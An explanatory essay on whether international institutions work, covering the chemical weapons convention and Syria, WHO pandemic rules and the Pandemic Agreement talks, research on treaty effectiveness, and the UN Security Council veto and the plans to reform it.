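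Routine inspections mostly take place at sites that a state has declared. To check for hidden sites, any member may ask the OPCW to carry out a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice and has no right to refuse, though it may cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, so no great power can block it alone.

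No member has asked for a challenge inspection in more than 29 years. A government that did might have to reveal intelligence sources, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect a challenge in return. The power to ask may still deter a state from planning a secret plant, because the state can't be sure that nobody will ever use it, but governments' fear of using it makes it weaker than the treaty's text suggests.

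Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, of which Russia had about 40,000 and the United States almost 28,000. Destroying the declared weapons took much longer than planned. The final deadline was April 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition in the world. Inspectors verified the destruction of the entire declared stockpile, which is among the largest disarmament achievements ever verified, but this is not evidence that states declared all their weapons.

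### Syria

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August 2013. UN experts confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to say who had fired it. The United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks, it agreed on a disarmament plan with Russia, Syria's ally, Syria joined the Convention, and the Security Council unanimously backed the plan. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, and despite the civil war, ships had removed all of it by June 2014.

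Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons programme. Its forces dropped chlorine from helicopters and in April 2017 used sarin again, killing more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW team, which the Security Council had created in 2015 to identify attackers, blamed the government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. Russia and China had vetoed sanctions on Syria earlier that year.

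In June 2018, members of the OPCW responded by voting 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to give its own staff the job of identifying attackers. The new team found the Syrian air force responsible for attacks including the one that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The vote is unusually clear evidence for the institutional explanation, because within a few months much the same governments faced the same question under two voting rules and reached opposite results. But the change of rule affected only what was officially known about the attacks. Suspension did not make Syria declare the rest of its weapons, and the OPCW had no stronger penalty of its own.

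After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, inspectors got the cooperation they had wanted for a decade. By then the OPCW suspected chemical weapons activity at more than 100 sites. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*. In November the Syrian state news agency reported the first destruction of a chemical missile from the old programme, again under OPCW verification (Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). The treaty and the inspectorate were the same as under Assad, but Syria no longer had a government that wanted the weapons and was protected by a permanent member of the Security Council.

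### Health rules before Covid-19

The International Health Regulations, which WHO members rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, bind 196 states. Before Covid-19, they required each state to build the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks. A state had 24 hours after assessing an event to tell WHO if it might be an international emergency, and 24 hours to send at least a first reply when WHO asked about a rumour. The WHO Director-General could declare an international emergency after hearing a committee of experts, but the resulting advice, including on travel, was not binding. WHO had no right to inspect states or penalise them.

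The Regulations also show that a UN agency can make law without every member's active consent. Under WHO's constitution, the Regulations and their amendments bind every member that does not opt out within a set time. A Charter amendment, by contrast, takes effect only after enough members ratify it.

More than half the members missed the original 2012 deadline for building their capacities, many because they were poor. Covid-19 revealed other problems. WHO picked up reports of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them the next day, but got no answer until 3 January. Chinese officials did not confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, but many governments with good laboratories and plenty of money did little in February. Others closed their borders against WHO's advice.

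Closing borders also punishes the country that reports an outbreak. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. A government that saw this might reasonably delay reporting the next variant, even if it cared a great deal about foreigners' health.

### Pathogens in return for vaccines

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. It adds duties to prevent outbreaks in animals and people, support health workers, spread the production of medicines and share technology on agreed terms. It explicitly denies WHO the power to order a country to close its borders, vaccinate its people or impose a lockdown. Many of the duties leave governments wide discretion, and the Agreement has no penalties for breaking them.

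The Pandemic Agreement's most specific promise is that participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produced them, donating at least half of that share. In return, they would get quick access to samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. The details are to be set out in an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". None of this is in force, because states cannot sign the Agreement until they adopt the annex, and the Agreement then needs 60 ratifications.

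The dispute over this exchange began long before Covid-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO members settled the dispute in 2011 with a scheme, limited to influenza, in which companies sign contracts promising vaccines or other help. Developing countries want contracts for other pathogens too. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need for Binding Contracts with Pharma* that almost every regional bloc that spoke at the September 2026 talks asked for them. African governments favour a system in which regional centres keep control of the data and companies sign contracts with WHO before seeing the data.

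The European Union opposes such contracts. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, criticised a "transactional approach" and warned that ideological polarisation could derail the Agreement. Indonesia replied for a group of developing countries that there was "nothing unusual" about wanting to know what each side had promised. Both camps describe their positions as matters of principle, but those positions also fit their material interests. The EU is home to large drug companies that want fast access with few conditions. Many developing countries have pathogens to share and no vaccine industry, and they remember waiting for Covid-19 vaccines while rich countries bought more than they needed.

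Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. The September round also left open which pathogens count, whether influenza is among them and which laboratories and databases take part, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). Negotiators now aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

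The United States will probably not join the pandemic agreement. It pulled out of the talks and rejected a set of 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations. President Trump ordered withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States had provided about a sixth of WHO's income and left without paying roughly $260 million in dues. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by a fifth and has shed nearly a quarter of its staff.

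American drug companies might still sign contracts with WHO, because a company can do so even if its government has left. But since late 2025 the United States has been negotiating health-aid deals with individual African governments, and these deals include access to specimens. A company that can get specimens through its own government has less reason to promise WHO vaccines in exchange for them.

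### Do treaties usually work?

Three cases are too few to establish a general pattern. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 study led by the health law scholar Steven Hoffman, draws on much more evidence. Hoffman told the campaign group Democracy Without Borders that a search of 11 databases returned 24,096 records, which included 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects in numbers. A co-author explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that only 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, reported their results in enough detail to combine.

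In the pooled results, only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. Agreements on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not. These results are averages, so some treaties in those fields may have worked well. Treaties that had an effect seemed to work more through social pressure and changing norms soon after adoption than through slow legal processes, which gives some support to people who put their hopes in shared values.

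The team also compared features of treaty design and found that only enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was linked to better results outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, according to *Most existing international treaties do not work*, a policy brief from Hoffman's research group, the Global Strategy Lab. This weakens the case for fixing the biological weapons treaty with inspections alone. But the finding may not carry over directly, because "oversight" can include both a committee that reads governments' reports and an inspector who counts shells. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a 2016 plan for a review of this kind, had already listed subject area and enforcement among the comparisons to make, so the team is less likely to have picked out those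 two results after seeing the data.

Countries can enforce trade treaties by retaliating in kind, which is hard to do with weapons or health treaties. If one country raises a tariff unlawfully, its trading partner can raise one in return, which hurts the offender and protects some of the partner's own firms. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with disarmament, which needs independent inspection because every state has an interest in every other state's compliance. No state would openly answer a secret anthrax programme by producing anthrax itself, and withholding vaccines from a country that hid an outbreak would help the disease spread. Contracts that trade samples for vaccines are an attempt to bring some of this reciprocity into health, so the "transactional" element that the EU objects to may be the most promising part of the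 Agreement.

*Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the Hoffman study. It doubts that a vaccine treaty would work without enforcement, but still considers such a treaty essential.

### Persuasion or punishment

Scholars of international law argued about enforcement well before they had much data. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this statistically, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they find the assumption plausible for three reasons. Officials save time by following a rule instead of weighing the advantages and disadvantages again each day. States help to write the treaties they join, so the terms usually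 suit them fairly well. Governments also feel some obligation to keep their word.

On this view, most breaches are not deliberate. The treaty may be ambiguous, the state may lack the money or skill to carry it out, or the required change may take longer than the drafters expected. Clearer rules, technical help and patient argument are therefore sensible remedies, while sanctions are costly and hard to organise. The late destruction of Russian and American chemical weapons fits this view well. Russia was short of money, and American communities fought plans to burn nerve agent near their homes. Other treaty members let both countries continue destroying their weapons under inspection, and the United States paid roughly $1 billion towards a Russian destruction plant.

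Ghouta and Biopreparat do not fit this pattern, but Chayes and Chayes accept that states sometimes break treaties on purpose and say only that it is infrequent. They also think a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance. That is reasonable for sulphur emissions, where 95% compliance brings most of the benefit. With smallpox weapons, a single violator could cause most of the harm that the treaty was meant to prevent, even if every other state complied.

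Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, object that high compliance may only mean that treaties require little. They compare states to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music. They care about a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The Cold War treaties on long-range missiles, for example, largely allowed both superpowers to build what they were already planning.

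Their argument that deeper treaties need stronger punishment can be put in a simple formula. Suppose a state gains g by cheating for one year, after which the others suspend the treaty for n years, and each year without it costs the state c. The state values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's. Cheating does not pay if

g ≤ c(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ).

A two-year suspension deters only cheating worth less than about 1.85c. Even a permanent one deters only cheating worth less than 19c, because the series adds up to 0.95/0.05. A deeper treaty raises c, since members lose more when it lapses, but it may raise the temptation g faster. In Downs and colleagues' example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Sustaining a 5% cut requires the threat of two periods of punishment, and no threat of this kind can sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

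World trade rules developed roughly as this predicts. Under the old trade agreement, either party could block a ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once. When states agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they reversed the rule, so that a ruling stood unless every member rejected it. Governments in effect gave up a veto because they wanted what the others offered in return. The arrangement still depended on powerful members, and since 2019 the United States has kept the trade appeals court from working by blocking the appointment of judges.

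The depth argument also applies to the weapons treaties. The United States had given up biological weapons before it signed the 1972 Convention, so the ban required little change from it. The ban required far more change from the Soviet Union, which cheated. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile in 1985, twelve years before the chemical treaty took effect, so not all of those 28,000 tonnes were destroyed because of the treaty. The treaty probably contributed more to the destruction of Russia's stockpile and to keeping other countries from starting chemical weapons programs.

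This argument risks being circular, because a critic can call any treaty shallow once states have kept it. Downs and colleagues concede that their measure is crude and that some deep arms treaties, such as the one that cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by 40%, had no enforcement provisions. They suspect these cuts owed more to the collapse of the Soviet system than to the treaties, which may be right but is hard to test.

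### Who signs which treaty

All this evidence is hard to interpret because states choose which treaties to join. Suppose 90 of 100 states do not want a certain weapon and sign a ban on it, while the 10 that want it stay out. Every member complies and every outsider builds the weapon, so comparing the two groups makes the treaty look perfectly effective, although it has changed nothing. Conversely, if governments join a health treaty mainly when an epidemic is getting worse, members will have more disease than outsiders, and the treaty will look harmful.

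States also choose a treaty's terms. They may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is, or insist on penalties where they most expect cheating, which would make it look less effective. Researchers can adjust for wealth, democracy and other measurable factors, but hardly for a government's private intentions, so Hoffman's finding on enforcement could be wrong in either direction. The finding also rests on 53 treaties out of more than 250,000, and researchers are more likely to study a treaty's effects where good statistics exist, as they do for trade.

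A treaty can also fail even when its members comply. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the number of whales crashed because the quotas were too high. With secret weapons, even compliance is hard to observe, and a violation that nobody can prove tends to be counted as compliance. For its first 14 years in the Biological Weapons Convention, until Pasechnik defected, the Soviet Union appeared to be a member in good standing, although some other governments distrusted it.

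## The Security Council veto and the attempts to change it

Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a decision on a substantive question, even if every other member supports it. Many critics think this one rule explains why the UN does so little about the most dangerous conflicts. The chemical weapons treaty gives no country a veto, so its members were able to outvote Russia over Syria in 2018.

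### Why five states have a veto

The veto is a narrower version of a rule in the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Any member of the League's Council could block a decision, which often led to gridlock. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed at Yalta in February 1945 that only the permanent members of the new Council would have this power. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the research organisation Security Council Report, gives several reasons for the veto. The League had faltered without the United States, so the founders wanted every major power inside the UN and committed to it. The major powers wanted to be able to refuse enforcement that might involve their own troops. The veto also let them restrain one another before a disagreement became a conflict.

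Smaller states objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference, particularly to its use over the peaceful settlement of disputes. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy of the draft, and the smaller states gave way.

By the end of 2025 the permanent members had used the veto 320 times, on 264 drafts and amendments. Security Council Report attributes 155 of these to the Soviet Union and Russia, 94 to the United States, 30 to Britain, 21 to China and 18 to France. Many early Soviet vetoes kept new members out of the UN. The United States cast its first veto only in 1970, but has since used the veto more than any other member, most often to protect Israel. Britain and France last used theirs in December 1989.

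The veto rule stayed the same throughout, but the number of drafts it blocked varied greatly. Vetoes stopped only ten drafts in the 1990s, when the permanent members got on unusually well and the United States was dominant, compared with 37 between 2015 and 2024. Rivalry among the permanent members explains the increase better than the text of the Charter does, although the totals leave out drafts that sponsors never put to a vote because they expected a veto.

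Security Council members have largely stopped following the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, although states never repealed it. Members followed it eight times between 1946 and 1951. One scholar cited by Security Council Report counted 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990, and hardly anyone has abstained on this ground since 1960. A better-drafted rule might therefore also fail to restrain the permanent members.

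### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

These are the main drafts that vetoes have stopped in three recent crises, with votes in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Date | Subject of the draft | Vote | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2022 | Russian withdrawal from Ukraine | 11–1–3 | Russia |
| 30 September 2022 | Russia's annexation of Ukrainian regions | 10–1–4 | Russia |
| 18 October 2023 | Humanitarian pauses in Gaza | 12–1–2 | United States |
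| 25 October 2023 | American draft on Gaza | 10–3–2 | China, Russia |
| 8 December 2023 | Ceasefire in Gaza | 13–1–1 | United States |
| 20 February 2024 | Ceasefire in Gaza | 13–1–1 | United States |
| 22 March 2024 | American draft on Gaza | 11–3–1 | China, Russia |
| 20 November 2024 | Ceasefire in Gaza | 14–1–0 | United States |
| 4 June 2025 | Ceasefire in Gaza | 14–1–0 | United States |
| 18 September 2025 | Ceasefire in Gaza | 14–1–0 | United States |
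| 7 April 2026 | Shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | 11–2–2 | China, Russia |
| 17 September 2026 | Experts monitoring sanctions on Iran | 11–2–2 | China, Russia |

Russia first vetoed a resolution on its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the day after the invasion began. The United States vetoed drafts on Gaza to protect an ally, Israel, rather than itself. It argued at various times that the drafts failed to condemn Hamas or to make a ceasefire depend on the release of hostages. Britain abstained on the earlier ceasefire drafts but eventually voted in favour of one.

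The Council could still act on both wars when the permanent member most involved allowed it. In March 2024 the United States abstained and the other fourteen members demanded a ceasefire in Gaza for the rest of Ramadan, but the fighting went on. In February 2025 ten members passed a short American resolution calling for a swift end to the war in Ukraine. Russia did not veto the resolution, but only after it had vetoed amendments that would have reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity.

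The Council has agreed on little about the Iran conflict beyond condemning Iran's attacks. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at its Gulf neighbours and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. On 11 March the Council condemned Iran's attacks by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining (The Journal, *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*, 2026). Bahrain then proposed a resolution on reopening the strait, which Russia and China vetoed. The Gulf states had wanted permission to use force, but Bahrain removed this before the vote (Agence France-Presse, *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The final text only "strongly encouraged" states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships (The Express Tribune, *China and Russia veto UN resolution on protecting Hormuz shipping*).

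Russia and China vetoed it anyway. The United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate that followed, records their explanations. Russia's delegate argued that even the weaker text would have been a "carte blanche" for further attacks on Iran, and recalled how broadly Western governments had read the Council's 2011 resolution on Libya. Both countries said their veto had helped bring about the ceasefire that the United States and Iran announced soon after the vote. The timing is weak evidence for this, because the United States and Iran had presumably been negotiating before the vote. But the draft didn't order anyone to do anything, so adopting it would probably not have reopened the strait either.

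The September veto by Russia and China had a more definite effect, because it blocked a US attempt to extend the mandate of the experts who monitored UN sanctions on Iran. Those sanctions had come back into force a year earlier through a mechanism that no veto could stop. *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Russia told the Council the sanctions file had closed in October 2025 and there was no legal basis even for a meeting. Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026). Because of the same dispute, the Council had still not agreed in August who would chair its committees for 2026, as Massoud reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

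### Ways round the veto

The oldest way around the veto is the Uniting for Peace resolution, which the General Assembly passed in November 1950, during the Korean War. If a veto keeps the Council from acting, the Assembly can meet at short notice and recommend what states should do, including the use of force. Nine members of the Council can refer a case to the Assembly, and because this is a procedural vote, no permanent member can veto it. According to Security Council Report, the Council has done this eight times, and the Assembly has started the procedure itself five times.

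The procedure had its best result early, in 1956, after Britain and France vetoed draft resolutions calling for an end to Israel's attack on Egypt, an attack they were about to join. The Council referred the matter to the Assembly, which created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, and the invaders withdrew. The procedure gave them a respectable way to withdraw, but they needed one because the United States opposed the invasion and refused to support the pound.

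In March 2022 the General Assembly deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, but Russian troops stayed. In December 2023 it demanded a ceasefire in Gaza by 153 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions, but the war continued. Its less dramatic recommendations achieved more. In November 2022 it recommended a register of the damage Russia had done in Ukraine, and six months later the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, set one up in The Hague. Other governments could create the register without Russia's cooperation, which a troop withdrawal required.

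In April 2022 the Assembly adopted another rule, proposed by Liechtenstein. Whenever a permanent member uses its veto, the Assembly must debate the matter within ten working days, unless it is already discussing it in an emergency session. The United States, Britain and France co-sponsored the resolution. Security Council Report suggests that drawing attention to Russia suited them and that they had little to lose, because Britain and France no longer used the veto and the Assembly already often discussed Israel, the subject of many American vetoes.

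The rule doesn't oblige anyone to explain a veto, but every member that has cast one has chosen to speak. By 30 August 2026 the Assembly had held 14 such debates and adopted no resolution in any of them, according to *The Veto Initiative* (2024), a handbook chapter that United Nations University keeps up to date. The prospect of a debate did not noticeably discourage vetoes, which stopped seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. There might have been more without the rule, but nobody can observe how many.

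Voluntary restraint would work if the permanent members that still use the veto accepted it, but they have not. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states support the proposal. A similar code of conduct from a group of smaller states has 130 supporters. Its signatories promise not to vote against any "credible" draft meant to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. As with treaties, the states that join are mostly those already complying. France and Britain, the only permanent members to have signed the code, have not cast a veto since 1989.

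### The enlargement of 1965 and the failure of 2005

The Charter can be amended even though all five permanent members must ratify any change. They once ratified an enlargement of the Council that only one of them had voted for. The UN had 51 members in 1945 and 113 by late 1963, many of them newly independent African and Asian states, but the Council still had six elected seats. On 17 December 1963 the Assembly voted to add four, by 97 votes to 11 with 4 abstentions. The Soviet Union and France voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained. Only the Republic of China, whose government in Taiwan then held China's seat, voted in favour.

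All five permanent members nevertheless ratified the amendment within two years. The Soviet Union ratified in February 1965 and the United States last, on 31 August, the day the amendment took effect. The permanent members were competing for influence among the new states, and none wanted to be the one that kept them out. Ratifying also carried little risk, because four more elected members could not override a veto. A permanent member's vote in the Assembly is therefore a poor guide to whether it will ratify an amendment, but the episode is much weaker evidence of whether one would ratify a limit on its own veto.

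The next serious attempt failed before any permanent member had to refuse ratification. In 2005 Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked governments to agree on a larger Council before a summit that September. The G4 (Brazil, Germany, India and Japan) proposed a Council of 25 with six new permanent members, presumably themselves and two African states. The new permanent members would not use a veto for at least 15 years. The African Union wanted 26 seats and an immediate veto for the new permanent members. A third group, which included Italy, Pakistan, Argentina and South Korea, wanted to add only elected seats, and several of its members did not want a neighbour in the G4 to gain a permanent one.

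The G4 needed 128 votes in the Assembly and could hardly get them without most of Africa's 53. They negotiated a compromise with some African governments, but an African Union summit in August refused to drop the demand for a veto. None of the three drafts came to a vote. China strongly opposed a seat for Japan, and the United States also disliked the G4 plan, so the plan would probably have failed at ratification anyway. But the first obstacle was disagreement among the states that wanted reform over who should benefit from it.

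### Would the current plans end the deadlock?

Most of the positions from 2005 are still held, and two people have since proposed plans that go further. Kishore Mahbubani, a former Singaporean ambassador to the UN, proposes what he calls a 7-7-7 Council. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, presented his plan to the General Assembly in 2024.

| Plan | Seats | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| G4 | 25 or 26 members, with six new permanent seats | Current vetoes stay, and new permanent members wait for a review after 15 years |
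| African Union | At least two permanent and five elected seats for Africa | New permanent members get it for as long as it exists |
| Mahbubani | Seven permanent, seven semi-permanent and seven elected | Permanent members have it |
| Stubb | Five new permanent seats: two for Asia, two for Africa, one for Latin America | No single state has it, and a member waging an illegal war loses its vote |

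The G4 plan would not have changed the outcome for any draft in the table of recent vetoes, because Russia, China and the United States would have kept the veto.

The African Union's demand could make deadlock more common. Suppose each permanent member has a chance q of vetoing a contested draft, and that they decide independently. The probability that no one vetoes the draft is then (1 − q)ⁿ, where n is the number of states with a veto. If q is 10%, this probability is 59% with five vetoes, 48% with seven and 31% with eleven, the number in the African draft of 2005. Real vetoes are not independent, since every Chinese veto from 2007 to 2025 accompanied a Russian one, but giving more states a veto can't make a draft less likely to be vetoed. The African Union knows this and says it opposes the veto in principle, but it argues that as long as some permanent members have a veto, it is only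 fair that African ones have it too.

Mahbubani's plan would give permanent seats to the United States, China, Russia, India, Brazil, Nigeria and the European Union. Another 28 middle-sized countries would take turns in the semi-permanent seats, each serving two years in every eight. He keeps the veto because he thinks great powers would leave a Council that could overrule them. The plan would replace two vetoes that nobody has used since 1989 with four new ones. The new Council would match the present distribution of population and wealth much better, and governments may be more willing to carry out orders from a body in which they have a voice. But the plan would not stop Russia or the United States from blocking a resolution.

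Only Stubb's plan deals with deadlock directly, but some deadlock would remain if "no single state" means that two permanent members could still block a draft together. United Nations University lists 20 occasions between May 2022 and August 2026 when a veto stopped a draft or amendment. A single state cast the veto on 16 of them, and Russia and China acted together on the other four. A rule requiring two vetoes would therefore have let through the ceasefire drafts on Gaza but not the Hormuz resolution. States would adapt to such a rule, and the United States would press Britain or France to join its vetoes.

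Stubb also suggested suspending any member that wages an illegal war, but somebody would have to decide which wars are illegal. He had Russia in mind, but a majority might also have judged the American attack on Iran in 2026 illegal. The rule is fairer because it could apply to the United States too, but that also makes the United States less likely to ratify it.

### The contest to succeed Guterres

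The veto also applies to the choice of Secretary-General, which has little to do with preventing war between great powers. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Assembly appoints his successor on the Council's recommendation. The Council has been holding straw polls, informal secret ballots in which each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". Kossaify reported in *Why the world is still waiting for its next UN secretary-general* (2026) that eight polls had failed to produce an agreed candidate by 17 November. Two more, on 20 and 30 November, also failed to produce one.

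Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led the tenth poll with 11 votes to encourage and 4 to discourage. Two of the four came from permanent members, who vote on red ballots to show where there is a possible veto. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates who entered late, had eight votes to five but only one permanent member against, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Guyana's ambassador, Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, also had eight to five, with two permanent members against. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had seven to eight, with three against.

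A candidate for secretary-general needs nine votes and no veto, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Without the veto, Grynspan's 11 votes would have been enough. She had ten in the first poll in July, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), so the contest might have ended before the end of summer. Members might vote more carefully if a poll were final, but this is one of the clearest cases at the UN of the veto being the binding constraint.

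Massoud pointed out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (2026) that the Charter has no provision for a failure to agree on a Secretary-General. After the tenth poll Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, said the Council might have to make "contingency plans", and some diplomats speculate that an under-secretary-general could act as caretaker. The Council has chosen late before, settling on Kurt Waldheim only on 21 December 1971. The Assembly set a precedent for bypassing the Council in 1950, when it extended the term of the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, by three years on its own authority after the Soviet Union vetoed another term for him. The Soviet Union refused to deal with him, and he resigned before the extension ended.

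### The Board of Peace

The United States has meanwhile created a body in which it does not have to bargain with other states that hold a veto. President Trump's plan for ending the war in Gaza included a Board of Peace, which he would chair, to oversee reconstruction. On 17 November 2025 the Security Council endorsed the plan in Resolution 2803, by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. The resolution welcomed the Board as a temporary administration for Gaza and authorised it to work with states to set up an international stabilisation force. The Council authorised both the Board and the force until the end of 2027 and asked for a written report every six months.

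The Board's own charter, which leaders signed in Davos in January 2026, does not mention Gaza and describes a general organisation for resolving conflicts. It names Trump as chairman. He invites the members, who serve for three years unless they pay more than $1 billion in the first year. Members decide by majority vote, but decisions need the chairman's approval, so a person rather than a state in effect holds the Board's only veto. Asked whether the Board would replace the UN, Trump said it might. Britain, France and China did not sign the charter.

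The Board cannot legally replace the Council, because its UN mandate covers only Gaza and its decisions elsewhere bind only governments that agree to them. The United States was willing to design an institution around its own president, but it still spent weeks negotiating Resolution 2803, which Russia or China could have vetoed. It wanted a UN mandate partly because Muslim countries whose troops it sought for the force were reluctant to send them without one. Russia and China disliked the text but let it pass, partly because the Palestinian Authority and Arab governments supported it.

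### Mearsheimer against Keohane and Martin

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether institutions like the Council have any influence of their own. John Mearsheimer made the sceptical case in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). Realists like him think that states have no higher authority to protect them and must therefore worry above all about power. In his view, institutions are "basically a reflection of the distribution of power in the world", and the strongest states create them to serve their own interests and ignore them when those interests change. On this account, the balance between American and Soviet power kept the peace in Cold War Europe, rather than NATO itself, which was the form the American side of that balance took.

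Mearsheimer also argues that states care about relative gains, or how much they get compared with a rival. If one state gains 5 from an agreement and its rival gains 10, both are better off, but the first may still refuse if its rival could turn the extra 5 into weapons. Inspections don't solve this, because the problem arises even if nobody cheats. Collective security, in which all members promise to act together against any aggressor, requires still more trust. Each state must believe that the others will fight for a victim in which they have no interest.

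Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They accept that states are self-interested and that powerful ones shape institutions, but they find it odd that governments would put so much money and effort into organisations that make no difference. They think institutions help self-interested states by giving them information about each other, making promises more credible, making deals easier to negotiate and helping them settle on one of several acceptable agreements. Institutions can also ease each side's worry that the other will gain more, by showing what each is getting. Martin's earlier research on economic sanctions had found that governments cooperated more when an international institution had called for the sanctions.

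Mearsheimer and his critics Keohane and Martin would all expect the Council to be useless against a determined permanent member. They disagree about whether it changes anything when power and interests stay the same. Resolution 2803 supports Keohane and Martin's view that it does, since American power was no greater with a UN mandate, but other governments were more willing to send troops. The forgotten duty to abstain supports Mearsheimer. The enlargement of 1965 is harder to classify. The permanent members ratified it out of self-interest, but the Assembly's vote had changed what was in their interest by making refusal embarrassing.

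Keohane and Martin admit that their theory is hard to test, because states design institutions to fit their interests, which makes it difficult to tell whether the institution or the interests caused a result. The veto is a good example, since the great powers made it a condition of joining the United Nations.

### If the veto vanished and the rivalry stayed

The Security Council operated without a Soviet veto for part of 1950. The Soviet Union began boycotting the Council in January because the government in Taiwan still held China's seat, and was still absent when its ally North Korea invaded the South in June. The Council was therefore able to recommend that members help South Korea. Sixteen countries sent combat troops under American command. The Chinese government in Beijing, which had no seat at the UN, sent its own army that autumn. The war killed millions of people and ended with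 the border roughly where it had been.

The Council's freedom to act helped the United States assemble a larger coalition, but it did not restrain the great powers. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in a war that the UN had endorsed. Truman had ordered American aircraft and ships into action before the main Council vote, so there would have been a war even without it. The veto was meant to keep the UN from taking sides in this kind of conflict.

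In the more recent case of Ukraine, the Council would have demanded a Russian withdrawal in February 2022, by 11 votes to 1, if there had been no veto. Three weeks later the International Court of Justice, where nobody has a veto, ordered Russia to suspend its operations, by 13 votes to 2. Russia ignored the order, although it was legally binding. Without the veto, the Council could have gone further than the Court and required every UN member to impose sanctions. But China and India had abstained in the Council vote, and both went on to buy large amounts of Russian oil. Russia itself had voted for the UN arms embargo on North Korea and later bought North Korean shells for the war, so a Council order does not always stop states that have strong reasons to trade.

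A binding order to stop arming Israel would have put the United States in a similar position. It could have obeyed, ignored the order or left the UN. Leaving is no longer far-fetched, since the United States has already left WHO, and the UN would have lost its largest contributor. In that case, the Council without a veto might have passed more resolutions but had less power to carry them out.

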